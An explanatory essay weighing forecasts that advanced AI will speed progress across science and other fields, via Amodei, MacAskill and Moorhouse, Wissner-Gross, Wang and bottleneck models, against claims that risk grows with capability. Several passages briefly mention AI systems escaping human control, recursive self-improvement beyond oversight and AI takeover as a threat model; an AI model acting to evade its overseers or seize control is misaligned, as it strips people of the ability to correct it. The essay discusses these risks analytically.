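# Does advanced AI multiply progress in every intellectual field, and does the same power multiply risk?

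## What the two sides claim

General-purpose AI can do many kinds of intellectual task. Earlier systems mostly did one, such as playing chess or filtering spam. In products such as ChatGPT and Claude, the same model can write software, summarise case law, check proofs and suggest experiments. Science, engineering, medicine and law consist largely of tasks like these, so a good enough general-purpose AI could speed up work in all of them at once. The maximalist case is that it will bring very large gains to all or nearly all intellectual fields within years or a few decades.

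Critics of this view mostly accept that AI is useful, but they argue that whatever makes it useful also makes its misuse, its errors and a loss of control over it more dangerous. Loss of control means that AI systems act against their operators' intentions and nobody can reliably correct them.

Both claims rest on the idea of leverage, which is how much one unit of human effort or intention can achieve with AI, for good or ill. A related term, dual use, describes knowledge or tools that serve both beneficial and harmful ends. The prologue of *Solve Everything*, a book-length plan that the physicist Alexander Wissner-Gross and the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis published in February 2026, illustrates both ideas with a fictional story. A student in a dormitory describes a guidance system for clearing debris from orbit, and a swarm of AI agents writes it in four hours for the price of a pizza.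 In the story, a government laboratory in 2024 would have needed fifty million dollars and three years, more than six thousand times as long. The prologue presents this as good news, but software that can steer a craft up to a piece of debris could presumably also steer one into a working satellite.

The claims depend on different levels of AI capability. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, defines "powerful AI" as AI that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields, can do anything a person can do through a computer, and works alone on tasks that take hours, days or weeks. It has no body, though it can direct laboratory equipment, robots and people. Millions of copies run at once, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Superintelligence, a higher bar, means AI that greatly outperforms the best humans in virtually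 every intellectual field.

A commenter in a LessWrong discussion, *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, objected that Amodei seems to assume five to ten years of AIs only somewhat smarter than the smartest humans, and gives no argument that progress would stop there. Amodei grants in a footnote that powerful AI will probably help to build better AI, but he expects the effect to be smaller than people imagine because extra intelligence brings diminishing returns.

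### Where the claims come from

Both claims are much older than the technology. Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, argued in 1951 that thinking machines would soon surpass human powers and that people should expect them to take control (quoted in Muehlhauser 2012). The British mathematician I. J. Good made the more hopeful claim in 1959. He expected that a good enough machine would design a better one, leading to an "explosion", and that people would then hand all the problems of science and technology over to machines. He left open whether this would lead to a Utopia. Good (1962) later predicted "an explosive development in science" once people could teach a machine how it was built and ask it for a larger and cheaper one.

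Later writers quote the version in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good opened that paper by asserting that human survival depends on building such a machine early, so he saw delay itself as a danger. Gizmodo's *Why a Superintelligent Machine May Be the Last Thing We Ever Invent* reprints the core of his argument. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity, including designing machines. It could therefore design better machines, an "intelligence explosion" would follow, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good concluded that the first such machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

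Good states both the promise and its condition in a single sentence. A machine that can design a better machine sets off an intelligence explosion only if the successive improvements do not shrink or slow down too quickly, and Good does not address their size in his argument.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, then at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, named both effects in the title of his book chapter, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008). In a draft, Yudkowsky (2006) argued that the word "intelligence" makes people compare Einstein with an ordinary person, when comparing humans with other animals is more informative. He said this mistake leads people to underestimate what AI could do, both good and bad. If he is right, someone who doubts the very large gains because they think intelligence matters little should also doubt the most extreme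 risks, and someone who believes in the gains cannot easily dismiss the risks.

### How much faster, in which fields, and by when

An acceleration factor is how long some amount of progress would take at the old pace, divided by how long it takes with AI. A century of progress in a decade is a factor of ten. People who speak of AI "transforming every field" may mean a factor barely above one, a factor of ten, or a change that can't be expressed as a factor.

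The modest version of the claim is that general-purpose AI gives useful help in most intellectual fields. It requires only uplift, the measured difference between what people achieve with AI and what they achieve without it. A chemist who uses AI to finish a literature search in an afternoon counts as evidence for it, even if chemistry as a whole moves no faster. Researchers can test this claim now, one task at a time.

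Amodei makes the best-known claim of a tenfold speedup. He expects powerful AI to deliver the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years, and he applies the same figure to neuroscience. At their extremes, those ranges imply a speedup of anywhere from 5 to 20 times. His essay also covers poverty, governance and work, but his reasoning for the tenfold figure concerns biology and neuroscience. He rejects the idea that superior intelligence would transform the world in seconds or days, because building hardware and running experiments take time. He finds it equally implausible that better-than-human intelligence would add very little.

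Others apply the same factor more widely. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought, argues that AI able to substitute for human researchers would drive a century of technological progress in a decade. A slide by Diamandis (2026) quotes the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil as expecting as much change between 2025 and 2035 as in the previous hundred years. A century of change in a decade is a factor of ten, but the slide also gives the figure "100X over the decade ahead", without specifying what grows a hundredfold.

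Kurzweil's claim has a fixed date, so it will have proved right or wrong by 2035. Amodei's prediction counts from when powerful AI first exists, which he thought could happen as early as 2026 or could take much longer. A decade of slow progress would therefore not refute him unless people first agreed that powerful AI had already arrived.

Wissner-Gross and Diamandis make the boldest claim, that nearly every field will be "solved" within about ten years. Wissner-Gross summarises their timetable in *Solve Everything*, a post on his newsletter, The Innermost Loop. Mathematics, software and physics come first, in 2026 and 2027. Chemistry, materials science and biology follow between 2028 and 2031, and energy, climate, food and infrastructure between 2032 and 2035. The plan also contains fifteen "moonshots", including human organs on demand, commercial fusion, a doubling of the healthy lifespan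 and a demonstration of mind uploading (running a copy of a human mind in software). Amodei does not expect mind uploading within his own window of 5 to 10 years, even with powerful AI.

In this plan, a "solved" field may still be full of open questions, as long as money spent on computing reliably buys answers to them. Wissner-Gross and Diamandis rank every field on a scale from L0, where nobody agrees on the rules, to L5, where the service is as boring and reliable as tap water. According to a chapter summary by the data business RDCO, AI handles 80% of the routine work at L3, customers buy outcomes instead of hours at L4, and at L5 results are limited only by the supply of computing power, no longer by the supply of talent.

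Physics looks like the weak point of the timetable. Wissner-Gross and Diamandis count it as "pure information", to be solved alongside mathematics, but Amodei notes that particle physicists already have plenty of theories and lack the accelerator data to choose between them. Daily Friend's *The Giddy Side of AI* (2026) calls the 92-page plan carefully considered and deeply researched, and reports that it has drawn a fair amount of both praise and derision.

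### What it means for risk to grow with capability

The reply also has weaker and stronger versions, which are easier to compare using one example. Suppose a new model doubles the benefit people get from AI.

- The misuse claim is that expected harm goes up too, by some amount. More people can do more damage, and their mistakes reach further.
- The parity claim is that expected harm also doubles, so that the ratio of risk to benefit stays where it was.
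- The cancellation claim is that expected harm more than doubles, or that it comes to include an outcome which would wipe out every gain. The usual candidate is existential catastrophe: human extinction, or the permanent loss of humanity's ability to shape its future.

The misuse claim is the easiest to test, because researchers can measure how much a model helps people with harmful tasks just as they measure how much it helps with useful ones. Even with such measurements, people can still disagree about safeguards. A model may be twice as dangerous as its predecessor with its safeguards turned off, but no more dangerous in the version released to the public. People who argue about whether "risk scales with capability" do not always say which version they mean.

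Parity is much harder to establish, because there is no agreed unit for comparing cured diseases with successful attacks. The cancellation claim partly avoids this problem, since an extinct humanity enjoys no benefits whatever the unit. But the probability of extinction rests on judgement that nobody can check against past cases. Common Dreams reports that Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel Prize-winning computer scientist, has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20%.

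### Holding both claims, or only one

A person can believe both that AI could bring enormous gains if people keep control of it and use it well, and that they might fail to do so, which could cancel those gains. Amodei believes both, and thinks that most people underestimate the upside as well as the risks. He describes the risks as the only thing standing between humanity and a fundamentally positive future, and he thinks the development of the technology and many of its benefits are inevitable "unless the risks derail everything". Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon similarly wrote in 2012 that an uncontrolled intelligence explosion could destroy everything people value, while a controlled one would benefit humanity enormously. The Forethought paper *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* likewise describes longer healthy lives and material abundance alongside a list of "grand challenges",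 including a takeover by AI systems that people have failed to align with human aims.

Wissner-Gross and Diamandis are harder to assign to either side. They describe a "Dark Path", but in Wissner-Gross's summary the disaster on it is a safety incident that freezes progress, and the harm they single out is losing the gains that progress would bring.

Some people accept one claim and reject the other. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, in his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, expects vast benefits and calls the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity a category error. Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, a physicist at the University of New Hampshire, rejects the premise of the maximalist case. She wrote in a post quoted by Common Dreams that there is no risk that superintelligence is coming, and that the danger lies in the "technofascists" who control the software. This version of the misuse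 claim does not depend on a great leap in capability.

### Alexandr Wang's statement of November 2026

On 22 November 2026, Alexandr Wang, the chief AI officer of Meta, made both claims in a long post on X. TheWrap quotes much of it in *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*. Wang expects AI to become the greatest contributor to progress in nearly every field. He adds that nearly every field could speed up "at a pace beyond what humans can understand or monitor", which would make the speed both the benefit and the hazard.

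Free Press Journal's *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'* traces Wang's reasoning from December 2024, when models began to ace a mathematics contest for American high-school students, to the Riemann Hypothesis, a problem about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open for more than 160 years. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had found a proof with the company's model Claude. The proof has passed several computer checks, and independent mathematicians consider it almost certainly valid, according to a Scientific American report that Free Press Journal cites. Wang argues that AI research is far less demanding than the Riemann Hypothesis, so he expects models to automate AI research, improve themselves (recursive self-improvement) and speed up research in biology, economics and weapons. He says AI still needs know-how particular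 to each field, "plumbing" and experimentation before it is superior in every field.

That last item matters more than Wang allows. Developing a drug or a reactor requires laboratory work, unlike proving a theorem, and experiment time is one of Amodei's main reasons for not expecting a century of biology in a single year. Physical requirements also limit harm. ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026) quotes Wang as writing that many physicists would agree that the discovery of the atomic bomb was a homework problem compared with the Riemann Hypothesis. But most of the Manhattan Project's money went on producing uranium and plutonium, which intelligence alone could not have supplied. The quoted passages also give no acceleration factor and no date by which a given field should have changed, so Wang's forecast is less specific than Amodei's or Kurzweil's.

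Wang's view of risk comes close to the cancellation claim. He finds it hard to imagine humanity keeping control of unconstrained recursive self-improvement, or of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than humans in every field. But he strongly believes that a good future is possible if the industry leaves its "default path". A day later he added that the path is not inevitable, and that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had called on all laboratories to devote most of their computing power to serving customers rather than to self-improvement. Common Dreams reports that Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, broadly agreed with the post but noted that Wang did not say Meta would slow down or stop.

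| Who | Gains | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Good | Machines take over invention | Good outcome only if people can control the machine |
| Amodei | About tenfold in biology and neuroscience, once powerful AI exists | Could derail every gain |
| *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* | A century of technological progress in a decade | Many grand challenges, including AI takeover |
| Wissner-Gross and Diamandis | Nearly every field "solved" by 2035 | A safety incident could freeze progress |
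| Andreessen | Vast benefits | Denies that AI will decide to kill humanity |
| Prescod-Weinstein | Denies that superintelligence is coming | Misuse by the people who control AI |
| Wang | Nearly every field faster, no factor given | Loss of control on the industry's default path |

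## The theoretical case for faster progress in every field

Behind the forecasts of tenfold progress is a short argument:

1. Intelligence is an input to all intellectual work.
2. AI can supply intelligence cheaply, quickly and in many copies.
3. In most fields, more intelligence yields more progress.
4. So progress speeds up in every field.

The conclusion that progress will speed up in every field goes slightly further than the premises allow. If more intelligence helps in most fields, then progress speeds up in most fields, and a claim about every field requires showing that it helps in all of them. Hardly anyone disputes the premise that intellectual work takes intelligence. Whether AI can supply that intelligence is an engineering question, and existing systems provide some evidence. The premise that more intelligence yields more progress matters most, because it determines how large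 the speedup is and how many fields share in it.

Amodei borrows an idea from economics to examine how much greater intelligence would speed up progress. An air force needs both planes and pilots, and once it has run out of planes, hiring more pilots achieves little. Research likewise needs data, equipment and time as well as intelligence. The returns to intelligence are how much more or better thinking speeds up or improves a task when everything else stays fixed. They are probably high for a mathematician stuck on a proof and low for a biologist waiting for cells to grow.

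### How AI could supply more intelligence

In Khosla Ventures' *AI*, the investor Vinod Khosla compares AI with the steam engine. Engines multiplied human muscle power, and he expects AI to bring a "near-infinite expansion of brain power". The comparison also suggests a limit on progress, because a tractor ploughs a field much faster than a horse does, but the wheat still takes months to grow.

The economist Noah Smith points out on his blog, Noahpinion, that the number of human minds depends on the birth rate, which nobody knows how to raise by much. Companies can add AI workers by building data centres. The cost of each AI worker has also fallen. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by the philosopher Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, reports that in late 2022 the model GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens, the short chunks of text that language models read and write. Less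 than three years later, a better model cost about $0.04.

Amodei's figure of 10 to 100 times human speed comes from how fast models read and write. A model reads a page in a couple of seconds and writes one in perhaps twenty. This speedup applies to the part of a researcher's work done on paper or on a screen.

The intelligence AI supplies is also likely to be uneven. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that AI is likely to be superhuman in some domains and subhuman in others, and to make surprising errors even where it is otherwise brilliant. If they are right, AI will add much more of some skills than of others, and how much a field benefits will depend on which skills it needs.

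### Amodei's argument from biology

Amodei, who has worked in biology and neuroscience, gives the most detailed argument for high returns to intelligence in a particular field, biology. He estimates that biologists make roughly one major discovery a year, and that these discoveries arguably drive more than half of all progress in the field. Most of them are tools for measuring living things or intervening in them. His examples include CRISPR gene editing, genome sequencing, new kinds of microscope, mRNA vaccines and CAR-T therapy, which reprogrammes a patient's immune cells to attack cancer. His crucial claim is that such discoveries could come ten or more times as often if there were many more talented, creative researchers.

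He gives three reasons for thinking that talent limits their number:

- A tiny number of researchers make these discoveries, and often the same people make several. This suggests skill, whereas a long random search would suggest that experiments are the limit.
- Scientists could have made many of the discoveries years earlier. Amodei says that people had known of CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it for general gene editing.
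- Successful projects are often scrappy, or began as afterthoughts, so ingenuity seems to matter more than large budgets.

All of these patterns have other possible explanations. Famous scientists attract good students and equipment, so a run of discoveries may partly reflect resources. In the case of CRISPR, researchers described the repeated DNA sequences in 1987, but no experiment confirmed that they form part of an immune system until 2007, and gene editing followed about five years later. Cleverer people might have run that experiment sooner, but they couldn't have skipped it, so the delay was not entirely a failure of imagination. People also remember scrappy projects that succeeded more than those that failed.

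More talent would help less if each discovery depended on the one before. Amodei accepts that some do, because they need tools that earlier discoveries supply. But he thinks many, perhaps most, are independent, and that researchers could make hundreds by connecting facts biologists already know. If so, millions of copies of a model could work on many discoveries at once. He stresses that he means a "virtual biologist" that designs and directs experiments and invents methods, since software that only analysed existing data would achieve far less.

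Amodei's forecast of 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine comes from speeding up major discoveries tenfold for 5 to 10 years. He assumes that everything else in these fields mostly follows from those discoveries, so progress as a whole also speeds up tenfold. If major discoveries instead drove only half of progress, and only they sped up tenfold, biology as a whole would move 5.5 times as fast, which gives 55 years of progress in ten.

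He is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but very sceptical of 100 years in one. Both 1,000 years in ten and 100 years in one are a speedup of 100 times, but a decade gives researchers time to run more experiments one after another. If one round of an experiment takes six months, a year has room for two rounds and a decade has room for twenty. Extra copies of an AI can run more experiments side by side, but they still have to wait for results before they can learn from them. Getting a century of progress in one year would require a lot of things to go right the first time, including animal experiments and the design of new instruments.

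Clinical trials are an obvious potential bottleneck. Amodei blames much of their slowness on drugs that barely work, because it takes a huge study to detect a small benefit. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against Covid in nine months, and he thinks two months would have been enough. If each drug takes about a year and only a few attempts are needed, he sees room for radical change within his window. But the vaccine trials produced results unusually quickly because so many people were catching Covid. Drugs against ageing would take much longer to show results, and Amodei says researchers will need a faster way to test them. He notes that researchers could double the human lifespan within 5 to 10 years without yet knowing it.

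### What limits intelligence, and how far AI can work around it

Amodei names five factors that limit what intelligence can do. The outside world moves at its own speed, data may be missing, and some systems are too complex or chaotic for anyone to predict. For example, an extremely powerful AI could forecast the motion of three bodies under gravity only slightly further ahead than present computers can. People also impose constraints through laws, habits and politics, and he says regulation or misplaced fear has held back technologies such as nuclear power and supersonic flight. The laws of physics set the final limits, such as the minimum energy a computer needs to erase one bit of information.

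He expects these factors to limit intelligence heavily at first and less over time, except for the laws of physics, which are absolute. An AI that lacks data can help build an instrument to collect it. One slowed by animal experiments can help develop a method that works on cells in a dish, and one that faces a slow approval system can suggest improvements.

This is plausible, but it doesn't include an estimate of how fast the workarounds would arrive. Amodei himself says the key question is how fast they arrive and in what order. Some of them are initially subject to the same limit they are meant to remove. For example, to show that a test on cells can replace a test on animals, researchers have to compare the two, which takes as long as the animal test.

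His estimates also become less certain as he moves away from biology. He extends the forecast to neuroscience, arguing that a few new tools drive progress there too. He is less confident about poverty, because economies are complex and depend heavily on what people will accept, and corruption and weak institutions add to the difficulty. He guesses that perhaps half of the health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years. For economic growth, he describes a "dream scenario" of 20% a year in the developing world, half from better economic decisions and half from the spread of new technology, but says it won't happen by default. At that rate, ignoring population growth, sub-Saharan Africa's income would rise from about $2,000 per person to roughly $12,400 in ten years.

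He gives a numerical forecast for biology but does not forecast any speedup for peace and democracy. He sees no strong reason to believe that AI will favour them, because conflict has two sides and AI can help both. If a government and its dissidents both get better advice, the benefits may cancel out. AI also seems likely to improve propaganda and surveillance, which help autocrats. He hopes that a coalition of democracies will keep a lead in AI and use it well, but people would have to carry out that strategy.

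### A century of progress in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse make a broader case. They treat all technology as a single total and ask how much research effort it would take to make technology advance ten times as fast.

MacAskill and Moorhouse start by comparing the growth of human and AI research effort. The number of human researchers, adjusted for how effective they are, grows by at most about 4% a year. The estimate for AI combines several trends measured up to early 2025. Developers were using about 4.5 times as much computing power each year to train leading models, and better algorithms were cutting the computing power needed for a given result by a factor of three each year. Multiplied together and rounded down, these give a tenfold gain each year. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that developers use the whole gain to run more copies at the same level of ability, so the same chips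 run ten times as many AI researchers each year. Computing power for running models was also growing about 2.5 times a year, which brings the growth in AI research effort to 25-fold a year.

They describe this as growing 600 times faster than human research effort, a figure that comes from dividing 2,400% growth by 4% growth. Comparing doubling times gives a much smaller ratio of roughly 80, because human effort doubles about every 18 years and AI effort about every 11 weeks.

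When William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse wrote "Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion", AI still contributed little to research compared with humans, so its rapid growth made little difference to the total. They expect that to change around parity, when AI contributes as much to research as all human researchers do. They think parity is likely within two decades and fairly likely much sooner, and they expect a century's worth of progress in a decade to begin soon after it.

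Next they allow for two kinds of diminishing returns. The easiest ideas go first, so each further advance takes more work ("fishing out"). Researchers who work at the same time also duplicate one another's efforts ("stepping on toes"). A standard equation from growth economics captures both:

g = α × S^0.75 ÷ A^2.4

Here g is the yearly growth rate of technology, S is total research effort, A is the current level of technology, and α is a constant. The exponent of 0.75 means 100 times the effort produces only about 30 times the growth. The exponent of 2.4 means once technology has doubled, the same effort yields growth only about a fifth as fast.

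With effort growing at 4% a year, technology in this equation improves by 1.25% a year. To make it improve ten times as fast, effort has to jump at once by a factor of about 21.5. It must then grow by 40% a year, because ideas keep getting harder to find. Over ten years, that growth multiplies effort by about another 29, for a total increase of a little over 600-fold. Without the initial jump, effort has to roughly double every year, or increase about 1,000-fold over the decade.

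MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this requirement with two scenarios for the decade after parity. In the conservative one, training runs have already stopped growing for lack of electricity, and other trends have slowed by about 30%.

| Growth after parity | Conservative | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power for training, per year | None | 2 times |
| Efficiency of algorithms, per year | 2.5 times | 5 times |
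| Computing power for running models, per year | 2 times | 2.5 times |
| AI research effort, per year | 5 times | 25 times |
| AI research effort, over ten years | About 10 million times | About 100 trillion times |
| Human research effort, per year | 1.04 times | 1.04 times |

They calculate that even the conservative scenario gives more than 300 years of technological progress in ten. To allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment, they then raise the required increase from 1,000 times to 10,000 times. The conservative scenario's increase of ten million times is still 1,000 times larger. One passage gives that increase as ten billion, but the argument holds with the smaller figure. They conclude that a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not.

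This large margin depends on a large extrapolation. The exponents come from economic history since 1930, a period in which the effective number of researchers rose about twentyfold, but MacAskill and Moorhouse apply them to a ten-million-fold increase. In a footnote, they try a more pessimistic equation, which they credit to the economist Phil Trammell, for the case where researchers run out of tasks they can do in parallel. Ten million times the effort then speeds up technological progress only about thirteenfold, even if ideas don't get harder to find. If ideas do get harder to find, they concede that the case "no longer seems clear".

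MacAskill and Moorhouse have several replies to people who expect physical experiments to limit progress. AI systems could re-analyse old data, replace some experiments with simulations, and spend the equivalent of millions of years of human work on designing the few experiments that matter most. Investors would also have strong reasons to pay for more laboratories. Economists have formally modelled how much such measures can achieve when one input stays scarce, and MacAskill and Moorhouse's tenfold allowance is mild compared with some of these models.

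Their conclusion is also about total progress across fields. They say that mathematics, computer science, theoretical economics and computational biology could together supply a century's worth of development even if medicine and particle physics made no progress. Their calculation therefore doesn't show that every field would speed up.

### AI that improves AI

In the conservative scenario, AI progress depends on people sustaining existing trends. The case for faster progress becomes stronger if AI takes over that work and recursive self-improvement begins. MacAskill and Moorhouse call one version of this a software feedback loop, because it improves algorithms without needing more chips.

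Such a loop doesn't have to lead to an explosion. When Xerox launched its first successful plain-paper photocopier in 1959, its engineers could work slightly faster on the next one. That was technically a feedback loop, but its effect died out almost immediately. The same could happen with AI. A first generation of AI researchers might double the performance of the next generation, which might then manage only a 1.5-fold improvement, with smaller gains after that. For progress to keep accelerating, each doubling of research effort must at least double the quality of the software, many times in a row.

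Data from several areas of software suggest that doubling the effort has generally more than doubled performance or efficiency. On that basis, MacAskill and Moorhouse put the chance of an accelerating loop at roughly even. They also see a lot of room for improvement, since language models seem to need very roughly 100,000 times as much computation as a person to learn. They project that, over the ten years from 2025, a software loop would raise the average growth of AI research effort from at least 12-fold a year to at least 50-fold.

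The philosopher David Thorstad doubts the best-known arguments for an intelligence explosion. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his paper *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, he thinks David Chalmers conflates intelligence with the ability to design intelligent systems. He also finds that many of Nick Bostrom's examples plausibly describe AI improving rapidly but give no evidence that it will. MacAskill and Moorhouse at least rely on measurements, though these come from the work of human programmers, who had not yet used up the easier improvements.

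Even a successful loop would strengthen only part of the case, because it would make intelligence cheaper, better and more abundant without making cells divide faster. AI would need machines to speed up physical work. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect robots eventually to build factories that build more robots, without being limited by human labour. In their example, automated factories can copy themselves in two years and use three-quarters of their capacity to do so, which doubles their number about every two and a half years. They expect this growth to start slowly because people would have to help build the first robots.

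### Did intelligence produce past progress?

In *Why AI Will Save the World*, published by his investment firm a16z, Marc Andreessen argues from history that intelligence has high returns. He credits human intelligence with advances in science, medicine, energy, art and many other fields, and with raising living standards by a factor of about 10,000 over the last 4,000 years. He adds that smarter people do better in almost every part of life, including income, health and parenting. He expects AI to improve all of these outcomes by augmenting human intelligence.

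His figure of 10,000 can't refer to ordinary income. American output per head is about $75,000 a year, and a ten-thousandth of that is $7.50 a year, which nobody could live on. The broader claim that people became enormously richer by thinking and inventing is much easier to accept.

But history only indirectly supports the idea that greater intelligence brings greater progress. Human brains have probably changed very little in 4,000 years, while the population has grown and people have accumulated tools, written knowledge, institutions and sources of energy. This suggests that progress comes largely from many minds building on shared knowledge, which supports the argument for large numbers of AI copies more than the argument for a single brilliant machine.

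The evidence about individuals is an even weaker guide to whole societies, because part of the benefit of being clever comes from outcompeting other people. If every applicant for a job becomes twice as capable, the company still hires one of them. Medical research is different, because a better drug benefits patients without taking anything from other researchers.

### Chollet's objection

François Chollet, an AI researcher who specialises in measuring what AI systems can do, has argued for years that intelligence brings less than its admirers suppose. In an essay quoted by Mind Matters (2018), he points out that billions of human brains have come and gone, and none has designed an intelligence greater than itself. In his summary of the essay, which Crivello reproduces in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, Chollet says that the environment limits people's intelligence more than their brains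 do, and that most human intelligence exists outside the brain, in civilisation.

The record of lone brains is weak evidence about AI, because nobody expects one model to work in isolation. Millions of copies could use the same libraries, software and laboratories that people use. Chollet's point about the environment is harder to answer. It implies that a better mind in the same surroundings would soon be limited by them, much as Amodei's biologist has to wait for the cells.

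In March 2026 Chollet added a more radical objection, which Smith quotes on Noahpinion. He sees intelligence as a conversion ratio, the efficiency with which a mind turns experience into an understanding it can apply to new situations. Such a ratio has a best possible value, so he thinks people are wrong to imagine intelligence as a quantity like height that can increase without limit. He compares raising intelligence to making a ball rounder, where further work changes very little once the ball is nearly round. He accepts that even smart people are not quite at the limit and that machines will have greater speed and memory, but he says people can get most of those advantages from tools.

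The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whom Smith also quotes, reach a similar conclusion for a different reason. They argue that many real-world tasks involve events that are partly random, so some error is unavoidable, and that people already perform close to the limit this sets. They predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained human forecasters on events such as elections.

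If Chollet is right, his argument most weakens the idea of a superintelligence that understands things no group of people could. It leaves MacAskill and Moorhouse's basic calculation intact, because its 25-fold yearly growth comes from running more copies at a fixed level of ability. Smith likewise replies that Chollet may be right about individual intelligence, but that AI could still transform the economy because companies can multiply it. How well this works depends on how different the copies are. A thousand copies of one model may well share blind spots, which would make the "stepping on toes" problem worse than it is among people.

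Smith's second reply relies on AI's speed. The German company Zeiss makes mirrors for chipmaking machines that are so smooth that, if one were the size of Germany, its largest bump would be a millimetre high. No single employee knows how the company does it, because the skill consists of many small tricks spread across the workforce. Smith suggests that an AI connected to sensors and cameras throughout a factory could find such tricks quickly, test small changes and keep the ones that work. It would need to process a lot of data very quickly, but it would not have to be cleverer than the staff. Each test would still take as long as the manufacturing process.

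The argument about memory challenges Chollet most directly. In *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, the blogger Towell argues that notebooks and databases store information without increasing how much of it a person can think about at once. Someone can write down 500 variables but still compare only about seven at a time, so they can't see a pattern that involves all 500. His example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, which succeeded where decades of human effort with supercomputers had not. Smith similarly suspects that parts of nature and society follow "cloud laws", regularities that are too diffuse for people to grasp but that a machine could. AlphaFold is good evidence that some such patterns exist. But it is a specialised system that learned from protein structures laboratories had spent decades measuring, and many fields have no comparable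 data.

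## Theories of what holds progress back

AlphaFold can quickly predict a protein's shape, which could take a laboratory years to determine. But new medicines are not arriving hundreds of times faster, because drug developers still have to find a compound that acts on the protein without harming the patient, and then test it in cells, animals and people. A bottleneck is a step that extra intelligence does not speed up and that therefore limits the whole process. Many economists who expect modest gains from AI base their case on bottlenecks, and accept that AI itself may become extremely capable.

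### How a slow step limits a fast process

Suppose AI can speed up a share s of the time a project takes, and makes that share k times faster. The remaining share, 1 − s, takes as long as before, while the faster part shrinks to s/k. The project as a whole then speeds up by this factor:

total speed-up = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

Computer scientists use Amdahl's law to work out how much one faster component speeds up a whole computer. By the same reasoning, if AI does the work that fills nine tenths of a project's time 100 times faster, the project takes 0.1 + 0.009 = 0.109 of its old time, so it goes about 9.2 times faster. Even if AI did that work instantly, the remaining tenth would limit the speed-up to 10 times. A tenfold speed-up therefore requires AI to remove at least nine tenths of the elapsed time.

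| Share of time AI can speed up | That share goes 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

The same AI can speed up some kinds of work much more than others. The examples here use made-up but plausible time shares and assume that AI does its part of the work 100 times faster (k = 100). A mathematician might spend 99% of the time on a proof thinking, writing and checking, all of which a computer can do. The proof then arrives about 50 times sooner. A software company might spend half its time writing and testing code, and the other half finding out what customers want and watching how they use the product. Its product arrives about twice as fast. A six-year drug trial might need one year for design, paperwork and analysis, and five for recruiting, treating and following patients. The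 trial still takes slightly more than five years, which is about 1.2 times faster.

Optimists reply that these shares can change. If researchers found a chemical in the blood that showed early on whether the drug was working, and regulators accepted it as evidence, the five years with patients could shrink to one, and the trial would go nearly six times faster. Amodei's argument that AI will find ways around its limiting factors amounts to a prediction that the slow share will shrink. When s is already high, even a small reduction in the slow share matters, since raising s from 90% to 95% doubles the maximum speed-up from 10 to 20.

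Simulation could also replace some experiments, but only for systems people already understand well enough to simulate. Clifford Sosin, whom Noahpinion quotes, argues that a better reasoner fills the gaps between known facts faster but doesn't produce new facts.

The formula also describes how long one project takes, but a field can run many at once. Ten times as many trials could eventually deliver ten times as many drugs a year, even if each trial still took five years. But the field would need ten times as many patients, clinics and staff, so progress depends on how many resources the slow steps need as well as how long they take.

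### Benjamin Jones's model of research

Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, asks how much progress a fixed research budget can buy. He divides research into many tasks, some for people and some for machines, and combines them in one equation:

rate of progress = ζ × Z^φ × (average of r^θ over all tasks)^(1/θ)

Here r is how much a team gets done on one task, and Z is whatever the research is meant to improve, such as lifespan or the efficiency of solar cells. The exponent φ determines whether progress gets easier or harder as Z rises, and ζ is a constant. The strength of the bottlenecks depends on θ, which is always negative in this model. The further θ is below zero, the more the weakest task determines the result.

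Jones assumes that the team divides its budget optimally between tasks, and that wages and machine prices stay fixed. He imagines that machines become infinitely good at the tasks they already do. If those tasks take a share s of the budget and θ is −1, progress speeds up by a factor of 1/(1 − s)². Official figures suggest that labour accounts for about two-thirds of research spending, which leaves a third for everything else, so infinitely good machines would make research only 2.25 times as fast.

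With s = 1/3 and infinite k, Amdahl's law gives a speed-up of 1.5, and Jones's model gives the square of that, 2.25. The first factor of 1.5 arises because the machine tasks no longer hold up the work. The second arises because the team moves the money it used to spend on those tasks to the remaining ones. His model therefore predicts a larger gain from AI, perhaps too large where money can't speed up the slow step. For example, hiring more laboratory technicians doesn't make cells divide faster.

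Much of the non-labour budget goes on microscopes, particle accelerators, materials and buildings. If AI performs half of the non-labour tasks, even infinite intelligence speeds up research by a factor of only 1.44.

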